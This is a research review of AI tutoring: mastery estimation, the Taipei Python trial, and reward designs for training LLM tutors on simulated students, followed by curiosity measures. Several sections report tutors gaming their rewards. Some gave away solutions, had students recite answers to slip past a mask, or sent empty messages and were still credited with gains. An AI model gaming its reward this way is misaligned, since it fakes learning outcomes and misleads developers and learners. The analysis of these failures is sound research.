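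Labelling the answers also introduces error. Three former mathematics teachers checked 166 of GPT-4o's labels for Scarlatos and colleagues and accepted 93 per cent of the correctness labels. For the last answer in each dialogue, GPT-4o was right only 76 per cent of the time, partly because there was no later tutor reply to hint at the right label. A live tutor has this difficulty with every answer, because it must judge the answer before replying.

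For now, a mastery estimate from dialogue is good enough for suggesting the next question but too weak for deciding that a learner can stop practising. Having the learner solve a few problems without help would give better evidence. Both papers studied only mathematics.

### From an estimate to a sequence of problems

The simplest way to use an estimate of what a learner knows is to keep setting problems on a skill until the estimate passes 0.95. A more complex tutor treats sequencing as a planning problem. It starts from an uncertain estimate of what the learner knows and looks for the next problem that leads to the most reward over the rest of the lesson.

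Rewarding the planner for raising a learner's estimated mastery is risky. If problems with generous hints raise the estimate fastest, the planner will choose those problems, whether or not students learn from them. Developers can instead reward it for matching a problem's difficulty to the learner's skill. Some systems choose the activities on which the learner is improving fastest, an idea linked to curiosity.

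Researchers have tried to optimise teaching sequences since the 1960s. *Where's the Reward?* (2019), a review by Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill, found that reinforcement learning did significantly better than other ways of ordering material in over half of the studies that compared them. It worked best when researchers constrained it with theories from psychology. Some of those studies compared it with alternatives that were easy to beat, though, and a later survey by the researchers behind the Taipei trial described below found that most experiments on adaptive sequencing used weak baselines or changed several things at once.

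Language-model tutors often choose what comes next without an explicit estimate of what the learner knows. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 20 modelled the learner's knowledge, and 14 of those used the result to choose a later action. Putting the estimate in a prompt may not be enough, since one study they cite found that language-model tutors responded only weakly to information about students' errors and skills.

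### The Taipei trial

The best recent evidence on sequencing comes from Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. In 2025 they ran a five-month Python course for volunteers at ten high schools in Taipei. Students watched recorded lectures and then practised with a GPT-4o tutor told not to give direct answers. The researchers randomly assigned half the students to a fixed sequence of problems, from easy to hard in each of ten modules, and the other half to a sequence in which an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem. The platform was otherwise the same.

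Students had to solve each problem before moving on, so the algorithm could not use eventual success to estimate what they knew. First attempts were little help either, because nearly all of them failed on small syntax errors. The algorithm therefore used the number of attempts. Some students resubmitted almost identical code, so a language model counted only submissions that changed the program's logic. This count explained 14 per cent of the variation in learning outcomes, compared with 8 per cent for the count of all attempts.

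The algorithm describes each learner with three numbers: how many attempts she will need per problem once she has learned all she can, how many more she needs at the start, and how fast she closes that gap. Each problem multiplies the remaining gap by exp(−τ(1.2 + a)), where τ is her learning speed and a is the problem's difficulty, from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard. This builds in the assumption that harder problems teach more.

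The algorithm can't observe any of the three numbers directly, so it keeps a set of possible learners based on earlier data and gives each a probability. If a student needs six attempts, the algorithm raises the probability of the possible learners who would probably have needed about six. For each difficulty level, it then simulates the next ten problems fifty times and picks the level with the highest average reward.

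The reward is 1 when the difficulty matches a target and falls by 0.25 for each level of mismatch. The target is easy while more than 60 per cent of the learner's gap remains, medium down to 40 per cent, hard down to 20 per cent and very hard after that. If the algorithm knew that a learner's speed was 0.2, it would aim to give her three easy problems, one medium and one hard before the very hard ones. At half that speed, it would aim for five easy, two medium and two hard. (In the trial, every student also had to do at least two problems at each of the three higher levels.)

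Chung and colleagues considered rewarding mastery directly but decided that this would ignore whether students stayed engaged. When they trained a different reinforcement-learning program on their alternative reward in simulation, it learned to choose the hardest level every time, and they had to add a further penalty. This failure was easy to spot because the program's choices no longer depended on the learner.

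The final exam took place on paper, in person and without digital devices. Among the 770 students in the main analysis, those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 SD higher (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.28). The advantage was 0.22 SD for beginners and almost zero for students who already knew some Python. The researchers also randomly varied the tutor's teaching style between guided discovery, structured repetition and a friendly study partner, but this made no significant difference to exam scores.

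Unlike a score from a model judge, the exam measured what students could do alone, and it covered material from as far back as February. But the size of the effect depends on which students the analysis includes. Of the 1,047 students who enrolled, 94 had no exam result and 29 were flagged for cheating. The researchers also left out 154 final-year students because technical delays meant the algorithm ran for only about half of their shorter course. This is a reasonable ground for exclusion, but including those students reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.12 SD, which is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

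It is also unclear why the adaptive sequence worked. Both groups solved about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent around an hour on each module and the other group half an hour or less, according to The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor*. In a statistical analysis, Chung and colleagues attribute almost the whole gain to greater engagement, measured by time and attempts, though they caution that this may not be causal. The adaptive group also got harder problems on average. The researchers tried to rule out difficulty as the explanation using pilot data from 28 students, but that sample is too small to exclude much. The trial did not test a fixed sequence with more hard problems, which might have done just as well.

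Chung and colleagues say that the gain of 0.15 SD equals six to nine months of additional schooling by some estimates. They assume that students in strong school systems improve by 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year, which makes 0.15 SD half to three-quarters of a year's progress. But those yearly figures come from broad comparisons of schooling, and the 0.15 comes from an exam on one Python course. A standard deviation may not represent the same amount of learning on both tests, so the effect in SD is the figure to use. Angel Chung, the lead researcher, told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

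### Signs of failure

A learner can practise a skill repeatedly without improving. Joseph Beck and Yue Gong named this wheel-spinning in 2013, and counted a student as wheel-spinning after ten problems on a skill without three correct answers in a row. A simple mastery threshold makes this worse because the tutor keeps setting the same kind of problem until the learner's estimate reaches the threshold. With the parameters from the worked example, the estimate for a learner who gets everything wrong settles at about 0.11, so the practice continues indefinitely. A limit on attempts fixes this if the tutor then does something different, such as showing a worked example, moving to an easier prerequisite or messaging a teacher.

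The Taipei algorithm could fail such a learner in the opposite way. It measures progress towards each student's own estimated ceiling, so someone whose performance levels off at five attempts per problem would move up to very hard problems, just as someone who levels off at one attempt would. Developers should therefore check absolute performance as well as progress.

Some learners get the right answers without learning, for instance by clicking through hints until one contains the solution, which researchers call "gaming the system." In a chat, they may ask for the answer and then say vaguely that they're stuck. The clearest sign is that a learner does well with help but badly on similar problems without it. Asking for hints quickly is weaker evidence, since confused learners may do that too.

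Knowledge tracing usually counts only the first attempt at each problem and scores a request for help as a wrong answer, as the teaching notes *KT Learning Lab 1* explain. This stops hints from inflating the estimate of what the student knows. But it also penalises a student who sensibly asks what a word means, and a tutor rewarded for raising the estimate would have a reason to discourage questions. It may be better to use separate guess rates for answers with and without help, or to leave out the helped answers.

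A learner may master a skill and then forget it. In standard Bayesian knowledge tracing, if the estimated probability that she knows the skill is 0.98 in March, it is still 0.98 in June if she does not practise in between. Adding a forgetting rate helps only partly, because the basic version applies the same rate between consecutive questions whether they are ten seconds or ten weeks apart.

A tutor can check for this by retesting each mastered skill without help, once straight away and once a few weeks later. Given the worked example's slip and guess rates, about 87 per cent of learners with an estimate of 0.95 should answer correctly. If far fewer do so straight away, many never had the skill, and the hints are the first thing to suspect. If most succeed at first but fail later, they have forgotten it, and the tutor should schedule more review.

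## Rewarding what the learner can do alone after a dialogue

A test that the learner takes without help is a good check on a mastery estimate. Developers can also use it to train a tutor, by rewarding the tutor for how well the learner does on the test after a dialogue. Training requires more tests than human learners could supply, so researchers use a simulated student for both the dialogue and the test. A typical training run by Macina and colleagues takes 25,600 dialogues, each followed by sixteen attempts at a test problem.

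The alternative is to have a judge rate the dialogue itself. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a mathematics tutor this way, using a judge that scores each finished conversation on eight qualities, including accuracy, withholding the answer and emotional support. Ratings can cover qualities that no mathematics test would detect, but they don't show whether the student can solve the next problem.

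If the tutor is rewarded for the student's success, a lot depends on the task and on how much of the tutor's help the student can still see while doing it.

### Predicting the next answer

In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) rewarded an LLM tutor for single replies. They used MathDial, a dataset of dialogues in which crowd workers played the tutor and GPT-3.5 played the student. At each point in a dialogue, they gathered four possible next replies, one each from the human tutor, GPT-4o and two smaller Llama models.

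Each reply got two marks. The dialogue-based knowledge-tracing model that Scarlatos, Baker and Lan had built earlier supplied y, the estimated probability that the student would respond correctly on the next turn. GPT-4o supplied r, an overall mark based on a rubric and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The rubric asked, among other things, whether the reply was accurate, pinpointed the mistake and held back the final answer. The combined score was

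λy + (1 − λ)r,

with λ normally set to 0.5. When two replies at the same point differed by more than 0.1, the pair became a training example, with the higher-scoring reply as the preferred one. The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate GPT-4o's replies. They then used 9,662 such pairs to make preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely, a method called direct preference optimisation.

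In one test dialogue, strawberries cost $50 a dozen and sell for $30 a half-dozen. The student worked out the income from a dozen but forgot to subtract the cost. The human tutor reminded her that the strawberries cost money and told her to try again (predicted chance of success 0.33). GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen for her and asked for the total (0.59). The newly trained tutor asked, "If $50 is for 12, how much is $50 divided by 2?" (0.84). The last two replies both got full marks on the rubric, so their combined scores would be about 0.80 and 0.92, far enough apart to form a training pair.

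The winning question may well be a sensible next step, but the student could answer it with arithmetic alone, without understanding profit. Scarlatos and colleagues found that the trained tutor raised predicted success mainly by setting smaller, more concrete tasks. They say that most of these tasks required more than simple arithmetic, but a reward for the next right answer will tend to favour easy questions unless another part of the objective discourages them.

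On the test dialogues, the average predicted chance of a right answer was 0.65 after the trained tutor's replies, 0.49 after GPT-4o's and 0.45 after the human tutors'. This comparison is biased toward the trained tutor, because the model that made the predictions also supplied the reward used to train it. The trained tutor's rubric score was almost the same as GPT-4o's. Two university students ranked replies by how likely they were to lead to a right answer, and on average both put the trained tutor first. But their rankings had a correlation of only 0.06, so they are weak evidence that the trained tutor's replies were better.

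Even a perfect prediction of the student's next answer would not show what she can do alone, because she gives that answer with the tutor's hint directly above it. Scarlatos and colleagues themselves suggest that later work should optimise for tests after the dialogue.

### Retesting on the same problem

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues moved the measurement to the end of the conversation. Their simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempts the original problem eight more times, and the share of right answers is the first part of the reward, s. A judge then reads the conversation with two different prompts, one about giving away the solution and one about the tutor's style, and runs each prompt twice. If all four verdicts are favourable, a is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The reward is

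s − λ(1 − a),

so a conversation that the judge rejects loses λ.

The student can copy from the conversation during the retest, so the reward subtracts a penalty, λ, when the tutor tells the student the answer. Suppose a student solves a problem 60 per cent of the time after good guidance and every time after being told the answer. Guiding then earns 0.60, while telling earns 0.75 if λ is 0.25 and 0.50 if λ is 0.5. To favour guiding, the penalty has to exceed the advantage that telling brings, which is 0.40 in this example but varies by problem and student.

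The researchers trained the same model with a range of penalties. The last column gives a teaching score from a separate model that was not used in the reward.

| Version | Rise in student's success (percentage points) | Solution given away | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
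| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |

Raising the penalty λ generally reduces both the share of solutions the tutor gives away and the student's success, but the trade-off is better at first. Going from 0 to 0.5 lowers the share given away by 64 points and student success by about 5. Going from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the share by another 20 points and success by about 10. The tutor trained with λ = 1.0 is an exception, as it did worse on both measures than the tutors trained with 0.75 and 1.25. The paper gives one result for each setting, so chance differences between training runs could explain this, and a developer should not expect to read the right penalty off the table.

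The student's success can't exceed 1, so with λ above 1 a rejected conversation always scores less than an accepted one. Yet the tutor trained with λ set to 1.25 still gave away the solution in 15.1 per cent of its test dialogues. One reason may be that a different judge marked the test. Another is that training only compares each conversation with the seven others about the same problem. If the judge rejects all eight, the penalty is the same for each and cancels out. Training then favours the conversation that left the student most successful, which may be the one that gave away the most.

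In a stricter version, every rejected conversation scored −λ whatever the student achieved, so if eight conversations were all rejected, training would not favour any of them. With λ at 1, this tutor gave away the solution in 5.3 per cent of dialogues, but the student's success rose by only 12.6 points, about as much as before the tutor was trained.

That small rise does not prove that the tutor taught badly, because a tutor that leaves the answer in the dialogue has an advantage when the student can look back at it. The same doubt applies to Google's LearnLM 2.0 Flash, which gave away the solution in 0.9 per cent of dialogues and raised success by 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that the model may hold back too much. It may also have scored low because it left the student nothing to copy, and this test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

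The two judging prompts also omitted any check that the tutor's mathematics was correct. The paper presents one dialogue as good guidance even though the tutor gives a wrong answer. In the problem, a pupil means to square a number on a calculator but presses the square-root key and gets 9. The number was 81, so the right answer is 81 squared, or 6,561. The tutor says that the answer would have been 81, adds that it is not giving the answer away, and congratulates the student for repeating it. The retest would have marked 81 wrong.

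The same problem also arises outside mathematics. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) describes a tutor for groups of students learning clinical reasoning. When an early version of the reward emphasised whether the group reached the right diagnosis, the tutor learned to reveal the diagnosis too soon.

### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

Macina and colleagues' training method, EDUARDO, still tests the student after the dialogue but changes the task and what the student can look at.

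The test uses a new problem with the same structure as the one in the dialogue. In one example, the tutor helps with a question about m, a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0, and the student has to find m² − 2m + 1. Since m² − 2m equals 7, the answer is 8. The test then gives r as a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0 and asks for r² − 5r + 10, which is 14. Remembering the number 8 doesn't help, but a student who has seen that the equation gives the value of a whole expression can use the same idea again.

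Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the new problems, then solved each one without seeing its intended answer. The researchers rejected any problem where the two answers differed, which left 8,671 pairs. These pairs test near transfer, and some of the paired problems are very similar. One dialogue problem asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and its test problem asks the same about 34,034. The two numbers share four of their five prime factors, so a student could reuse much of the working from the dialogue.

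Before the test, a program replaces everything the tutor said with "(hidden)". The student can still see their own messages during the test, so the tutor can improve the result only through what it gets the student to write.

The student attempts the test problem sixteen times with no conversation at all, and the share of right answers is p. It also makes sixteen attempts with the masked conversation in view, and the share of right answers is q. The gain is

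(q − p) / (1 − p) if q is greater than p, and

q − p otherwise.

The first formula is the normalised learning gain, which is the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible. If the student gets 0.40 right before the dialogue and 0.55 after it, the gain is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. A weaker student who started at 0.10 would have the same gain after reaching 0.325. Falls are not divided, so if the first student dropped to 0.30, the gain would be −0.10. Dividing a fall by the largest improvement possible would make little sense, since a fall from 0.75 to 0.50 would then count as −1.

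The reward also depends on two gates, which are pass-or-fail conditions that a judge applies to the conversation:

- If the conversation passes both gates and the gain is positive, the reward is the gain multiplied by a brevity factor between 0 and 1.
- If it passes both and the gain is zero or negative, the reward is the gain.
- If it fails either gate, the reward is −0.2.

The brevity factor discourages lectures. The tutor has a budget of 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each message and 512 for the private reasoning before it. Text within the budget counts in full, while a message twice as long as the budget counts for half. The formula weights each message by its length, because otherwise a tutor could hide one long lecture among several short messages. With a brevity factor of 0.8, a gain of 0.25 gives a reward of 0.20. A mathematical error in the same conversation would have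 made the reward −0.2.

The no-handover gate is stricter than a ban on stating the answer. A conversation also fails if the tutor names the key method before the student has attempted anything, or lays out the steps so fully that only arithmetic remains. Phrasing the hint as a question does not avoid this, because asking what the student gets by factoring out x still tells the student to factor out x. The tutor may name a method after the student has made an attempt, or demonstrate the idea on a different example.

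The correctness gate rejects a conversation if the tutor says something false or if a student's mistake is still uncorrected at the end. It now also rejects a conversation if the tutor gets the student to recite what the tutor has supplied. This rule closes a loophole in the mask that appeared during development, when some tutors gave the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which turned the tutor's words into the student's own notes.

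In the earlier design, the penalty had to outweigh a real advantage from telling the student the answer. Here telling should bring little or no advantage, so there is much less to balance, and Macina and colleagues used the same settings for models of four sizes, from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters. Oddly, though, the fixed −0.2 means that a conversation that passes both gates but lowers the student's success by more than 0.2 scores below one in which the tutor gives the answer.

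### Why the tutor went on telling

The researchers retrained their smallest model several times, leaving out one part of the design each time to find out what that part does. The last column shows how often a separate scoring model rated the AI tutor's reply above a human tutor's at the same point in a MathDial dialogue.

| Version | Simulated gain | Solution handover | Preferred to human tutor |
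|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |
| Without a new problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The 13 per cent figure is unreliable because about 27 per cent of that tutor's messages reached the student empty, and so couldn't reveal anything. The tutor had often used up its allowance on private reasoning.

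When the researchers removed the gates, handover doubled but the simulated gain hardly changed. The increase in handover is surprising at first, because handover seems to waste a turn if the student can't see the tutor's words and faces a new problem. Training might therefore be expected to eliminate it.

But reinforcement learning changes a habit only when the habit affects the reward. Suppose the tutor holds sixteen conversations about one problem. It hands over the solution in eight of them, and the two sets of eight average the same gain, 0.24. Handover is as common in the higher-scoring conversations as in the others, so training doesn't discourage it, and a model that tended to give answers before training keeps doing so. With the gates, the eight conversations with handover score −0.2 and the rest still average 0.24 (before any deduction for length). This large, consistent difference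 lets training reduce handover.

Macina and colleagues found that their simulated student gained about 0.24 whether it built the answer itself or copied it. Telling did no harm to the score because a student that copies out the tutor's method still has that method in its notes. This could also explain the 47 per cent in the version without a new problem, where the student can write the answer down during the dialogue and reuse it in the test. The reward then favours telling again and works against the gate.

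Part of the gain may have little to do with the tutor. Two small models that gave away the solution in 83 and 93 per cent of their dialogues still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14. One was a tutor trained by the earlier method of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, and the other was the same model before that training. Competent tutors, including Google's best models, scored not much higher, between 0.19 and 0.29. Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts, because working on one problem prepares the student for a similar one. During development, some tutors exploited this by sending messages with no content and were still credited with the gain. It would help to run the same test after conversations in which the "tutor" says only "go on", and to count only the gain above that level as teaching.

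Simulated gain is therefore a poor way to rank tutors, as the researchers say, though it can be useful for training them. The weakness of handover rates is that they depend heavily on who is judging. The same untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had a rate of 93 per cent here but gave away the solution in 29.3 per cent of dialogues in the earlier study, which used a different judge, rubric and tutor instructions. Such rates can be compared only within a study.

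The comparison also uses only one training run per version, at one model size. The gap between 31 and 61 per cent is much larger than the sampling error from 494 test problems, but another run with different random choices might have produced somewhat different tutors. The smaller differences in the table are less reliable.

### Beyond one simulated student

EDUARDO's tutors trained by teaching one fixed student model, so they could have learned that model's particular weaknesses instead of how to teach. To check, the researchers tested the 27-billion-parameter tutor in simulated conversations with a different student and a different judge. Its score for rigour was 0.44, up from 0.31 before training, and its score for avoiding excessive help was 0.76, up from 0.52, so some of what it learned evidently carried over.

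The untrained model improved even more when its prompt included the scoring rubric, reaching 0.60 for rigour and 0.81 for avoiding excessive help. On these two measures, adding the rubric helped more than reinforcement learning did, but the prompted model used about seven times as much private reasoning per message, which would keep a learner waiting. The trained model with the same rubric did better still, at 0.67 and 0.86, so combining the two approaches can bring further gains. As with Claude Opus 4.8, though, the tutor may simply have learned from the rubric what the judge would reward.

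The simulated student can also be based on real learners. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on the records of chess players, learners of English and mathematics students, then used the chess model to train a tutor. The tutor comments on a player's bad move, the simulated player chooses again, and a chess program measures how much better the new move is. The tutor's reward is this improvement multiplied by two scores, one for following the intended teaching style and one for describing the board correctly. Chess players who did not know which tutor they were rating found no misleading errors in 90.5 per cent of its explanations, compared with 75.7 per cent before reinforcement learning. With GPT-5.4 as the simulated student, the figure was 71.6 per cent.

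Only the version with the more realistic student included the score for describing the board correctly in its reward, so that score, rather than the student, may explain much of the gain in accuracy. The simulated player also retries the same position with the tutor's comment in view, so a tutor could raise the main part of the reward by naming the best move. Only the style score discourages this.

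Simulated students may not closely resemble human learners. Macina and colleagues note that language models lack the working memory, feelings and developmental misconceptions of people. None of the papers that trained tutors on a student's success measured what human learners gained from those tutors. EDUARDO's evidence also covers only mathematics, and only new problems that closely resemble the old ones.

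### The one-problem horizon

A reward's horizon is the period over which it counts the consequences of the tutor's actions. EDUARDO's horizon is one conversation about one problem and the test immediately after it. The reward formula contains no list of good teaching moves, so changes in the tutor's behavior are a clue to what increases the reward within that period.

The researchers had a judge sort the tutor's messages into thirteen kinds of move, before and after training the 27-billion-parameter model.

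| Move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Asking guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking for justification | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Encouragement and affirmation | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The no-handover gate would produce the fall in explaining and supplying answers. The rise in requests for justification is more interesting, because neither the gates nor the gain formula includes them. When the tutor asks the student to justify a step, the student writes out its reasoning, and that text remains unmasked and available in the test. In one conversation, the student has to say which of two sequences is arithmetic. The untrained model explains that one adds 2 each time while the other multiplies by 2, and tells the student which option to check. The trained tutor asks what the key difference is, and the student writes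 the explanation.

Macina and colleagues describe this as a discovery by the training process. That is partly fair, but the tutor was told during training that students remember best what they work out and put into their own words. The gates had also closed off the easiest alternatives, so some of the extra requests for justification might have appeared without the mask. Settling this would require comparing the mix of moves in tutors trained with and without each part of the design.

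The tutor stopped asking the learner to work independently. Having a learner work alone is part of fading, the gradual withdrawal of help, and most teachers would regard it as essential. The benefit appears over several problems, as the learner comes to need the tutor less. In a conversation about a single problem, leaving the learner alone gives up a chance to draw out more useful notes before the test, and there are no later problems on which the learner could show independence.

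The low rate of encouragement has a different cause. Independent work lowered the reward within the horizon, whereas encouragement probably had no effect on it, because the simulated student does not lose heart. Training did not change the rate of encouragement for the same reason that it did not change the rate of telling when there were no gates. A discouraged child might give up on the subject next week, but the reward does not include such consequences.

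To reward fading, the gradual withdrawal of help, a training episode could consist of five related problems, with a deduction for help on the later ones and a test at the end. However, each episode would take about five times as much computation, and it would be even harder to tell from the reward which of the tutor's messages had helped.

Testing the student a week later is harder still. EDUARDO's student has no memory outside the transcript, so it can't forget, and a delayed test would give the same result as an immediate one. A simulated student would need a lasting record of what it knows, with realistic rules for how that knowledge grows and fades. Yang and colleagues say simulators should develop in this direction.

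Until then, developers could use a separate program, rather than the trained model, to decide when to reduce the tutor's help. The Taipei trial divided the work similarly, with a separate algorithm looking ten problems ahead to choose the next one while the language model handled the conversation. For example, after a learner has solved two problems of the same kind with few hints, the program could keep the tutor silent on the third until she submits her own attempt.

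## Curiosity: measuring the wish to find out

Researchers have to infer curiosity from what people say about themselves or from what they do when they have a choice, because no test question can prove that a learner wants to know more. Learners often have little choice with a tutor, since the tutor sets the tasks and asks most of the questions.

### What curiosity is

Much of the modern research goes back to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who began publishing experiments on curiosity in the 1950s. As Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curiosity and Metacognition*, Berlyne saw curiosity as an unpleasant state of uncertainty that drives people to look for information. On his account, the more uncertain a situation is, the more curious people become. In 1994 George Loewenstein proposed the information-gap theory, which holds that curiosity arises when people notice a gap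 between what they know and what they want to know. In a 2009 experiment with trivia questions, people were least curious when this gap was very wide or very narrow, that is, when they had no idea of the answer or felt sure they knew it.

A pupil won't wonder whether there is a largest prime number if she has never heard of primes or already knows the proof that there isn't one. But if she has just noticed that primes get rarer as numbers get bigger, she may well ask whether they run out. If the theory is right, a tutor can make her curious by helping her notice the gap in her knowledge, and can end her curiosity by filling that gap at once.

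Psychologists also distinguish curiosity as a state, which may last only seconds, from curiosity as a trait, which is a person's lasting tendency to enter that state. A good puzzle can change the state immediately but is unlikely to change the trait. Developers who promise "curious learners" usually mean the trait, but most of the data in a tutor's logs is at best evidence of the state.

### Four kinds of measure

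| Measure | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | A general tendency, including outside lessons | Brief changes, and gaps between what people say and do |
| Questions asked | Gaps that the learner has noticed and can put into words | Curiosity in shy learners and in those who look things up themselves |
| Free exploration | What the learner chooses when several things are on offer | The reason for the choice, and interest in anything not on offer |
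| Pursuit after the tutor is gone | Interest that lasts without prompting | Interest that the lesson has already satisfied |

The Five-Dimensional Curiosity Scale is a questionnaire that measures curiosity as a trait with five dimensions, which are the pleasure of exploring, unease at not knowing something, tolerance of the stress that novelty brings, interest in other people, and thrill-seeking. The total score would be a poor objective for a history tutor, because its developer would care about the first two dimensions and has no reason to want pupils to seek more thrills. Researchers who work with children often use a different questionnaire, which asks whether pupils see questions as useful and whether they fear what classmates will think of them for asking. It measures opinions about curiosity, so a child could come to approve of curiosity and score higher without becoming more curious.

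Exploration tasks measure curiosity without relying on what children say. *Pedagogical Agents for Fostering Question-Asking Skills in Children* (Alaimi, Law and colleagues, 2020) describes one by Jamie Jirout and David Klahr, in which children chose between options with more or less uncertainty about what they would find. Children who preferred more uncertainty counted as more curious. They also asked more questions and used them better to solve simple problems. Agreement between two such different measures is evidence that both are valid. But more exploration does not guarantee more learning. In a 2015 experiment by Goren Gordon and colleagues, children who played with a robot that acted curious explored more than those with an ordinary robot but did not learn significantly more.

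There is little evidence about what learners pursue after the help ends. Desvaux and colleagues reviewed attempts to foster curiosity in schools and found that few had shown lasting effects on how pupils learn in natural settings.

### Teaching children to ask questions

Most experiments with tutoring programs have measured curiosity by the questions children ask. They usually distinguish convergent questions, whose answers are in the text the child has just read, from divergent questions, whose answers are not. A divergent question doesn't have to be deep. "How many different Nobel prizes are there?" counts as divergent if the text doesn't give the number.

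Alaimi and colleagues recruited 95 French fifth-graders and, after removing absentees and unusable data, analysed the results of 72. The children worked with a scripted agent on three days in one week. On the first day they read short articles, and the agent showed them two answers at a time, one from the article and one from outside it. They picked one and wrote a question that would lead to it, so their choice decided whether the question would be convergent or divergent. On the second day the agent showed three answers and suggested a word to start the question. Two of the three answers called for divergent questions in one group and convergent questions in the other. The third day repeated the first with new articles.

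With the divergent agent, 61 per cent of the questions were divergent. That sounds high, but a child who picked answers at random would have chosen a divergent one two-thirds of the time, which comes to about 60 per cent after allowing for the one question in ten that the researchers rejected as badly formed. The agent may still have helped, because children left to themselves avoided divergent questions. On the first day they wrote an average of 2.25 out of 9, where random choice would have given about 4. (The result for the convergent group is unclear. The paper gives it as 6 per cent and also as an average of 6.85 questions out of 18, which would be 38 per cent.)

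On the third day, without the agent's suggestions, the average was 3.14 out of 9. The average rose by a similar amount in both groups, including the one the agent had steered towards convergent questions. The children could also write more questions in a minute, 9.0 compared with 6.8 before. Either kind of practice may have helped, or the children may have got used to the task. The experiment could not separate these explanations because it had no third group without practice.

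The children's opinions of curiosity did not change significantly. This is weak evidence that their curiosity stayed the same, because three days is a short time to change an attitude and the questionnaire did not measure how curious they were. Their parents rated the children's curiosity, but only once, before the experiment. In the divergent group, these ratings correlated at 0.36 with the number of divergent questions, so the two measures overlap somewhat.

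In *Conversational agents for fostering curiosity-driven learning in children*, Abdelghani, Oudeyer and colleagues (2022) also gave children a chance to explore. Fifty-one French children, aged about 9 or 10, practised writing divergent questions. One group got only the start of a question, such as "What difference". The other group also got a possible answer, such as a sentence saying that a vaccine prevents a disease while medication treats it. In the next session, neither group had cues. The children could watch three short videos and unlock six more, each time by typing a question about the video they had just seen. They could stop once they had opened three.

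The group that had practised with answers explored for an average of 1,593 seconds, compared with 1,223 for the other group. Its quiz scores also rose by an average of 0.25, on a scale where 1 is the highest score any child reached, while the other group's scores did not rise.

This is closer to a measure of curiosity, because the children were free to stop. However, they had to write a question to see each new video, and the training had probably made that easier for one group. The exploration times are also hard to interpret. The nine 90-second videos last 13.5 minutes in total, so both groups spent a good part of their time on something other than watching each video once, much of it probably writing questions. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they enjoyed the work for its own sake.

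Writing cues by hand is slow, so in *GPT-3-driven pedagogical agents for training children's curious question-asking skills* (2022), Abdelghani, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3 write them in advance. The researchers checked its output, and no child talked to the model. They split the 75 children, again about 9 or 10 years old, into three groups. Two groups got closed cues, which led to one particular question. People wrote the cues for one of these groups, and GPT-3 wrote them for the other. The third group got open cues from GPT-3, which were two keywords and a suggested start to a question. After a text about Louis Pasteur, the keywords "canning" and "freezing" might lead one child to ask how canning works and another to ask whether pasteurisation is better than freezing.

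The two groups with closed cues did about equally well, but with some 25 children in each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The group with open cues asked a larger share of divergent questions than either closed-cue group, and was the only one in which that share correlated significantly with parents' ratings of curiosity. A likely reason is that open cues leave room for a child's own interests, while closed cues mainly test whether she can work out the intended question.

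Afterwards all three groups wrote more divergent questions in a two-minute test on paper, and no group improved significantly more than the others. The children's opinions of curiosity also rose, unlike in the 2020 experiment. But this study had no untrained group either, and the researchers had explained in the first session what a divergent question is, so some of the improvement may only show that the children remembered what the researchers were looking for.

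All three experiments probably taught children the skill of asking questions, but the evidence that they made children more curious is weak. The skill is still worth having, because curious children may stay silent when they don't notice what they don't know, fear their classmates' judgement or can't phrase the question. To test whether training also strengthens the wish to find out, researchers could give trained and untrained children interesting material a month later without telling them to ask anything. If the trained children ask more questions even then, they have probably become more curious, but if they ask better questions only when told to, they have learned just the skill.

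### Learning progress as an objective

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, a co-author of all three experiments, first studied curiosity in robots. In one of his experiments, a robot tried movements and predicted what each would do. It tended to repeat the kinds of movement for which its predictions were improving fastest, and it moved from simple activities to harder ones without being programmed to follow that order. The learning-progress hypothesis holds that people similarly find it rewarding to notice that they are getting better at something, and that this keeps them exploring.

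Clement, Roy and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, used this idea to choose exercises. A multi-armed bandit is a problem about a gambler facing several slot machines that pay out at unknown rates. She has to divide her coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might turn out to pay more. In the tutoring version, each machine is a type of exercise and the payout is the learner's progress on it. The simpler of their two algorithms, called ZPDES, estimates progress by comparing recent answers with slightly older ones:

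progress = (share right in the last n attempts) − (share right in the n attempts before those)

Suppose n is 20 and a pupil has been working on three topics.

| Topic | Earlier success | Recent success | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding whole numbers | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
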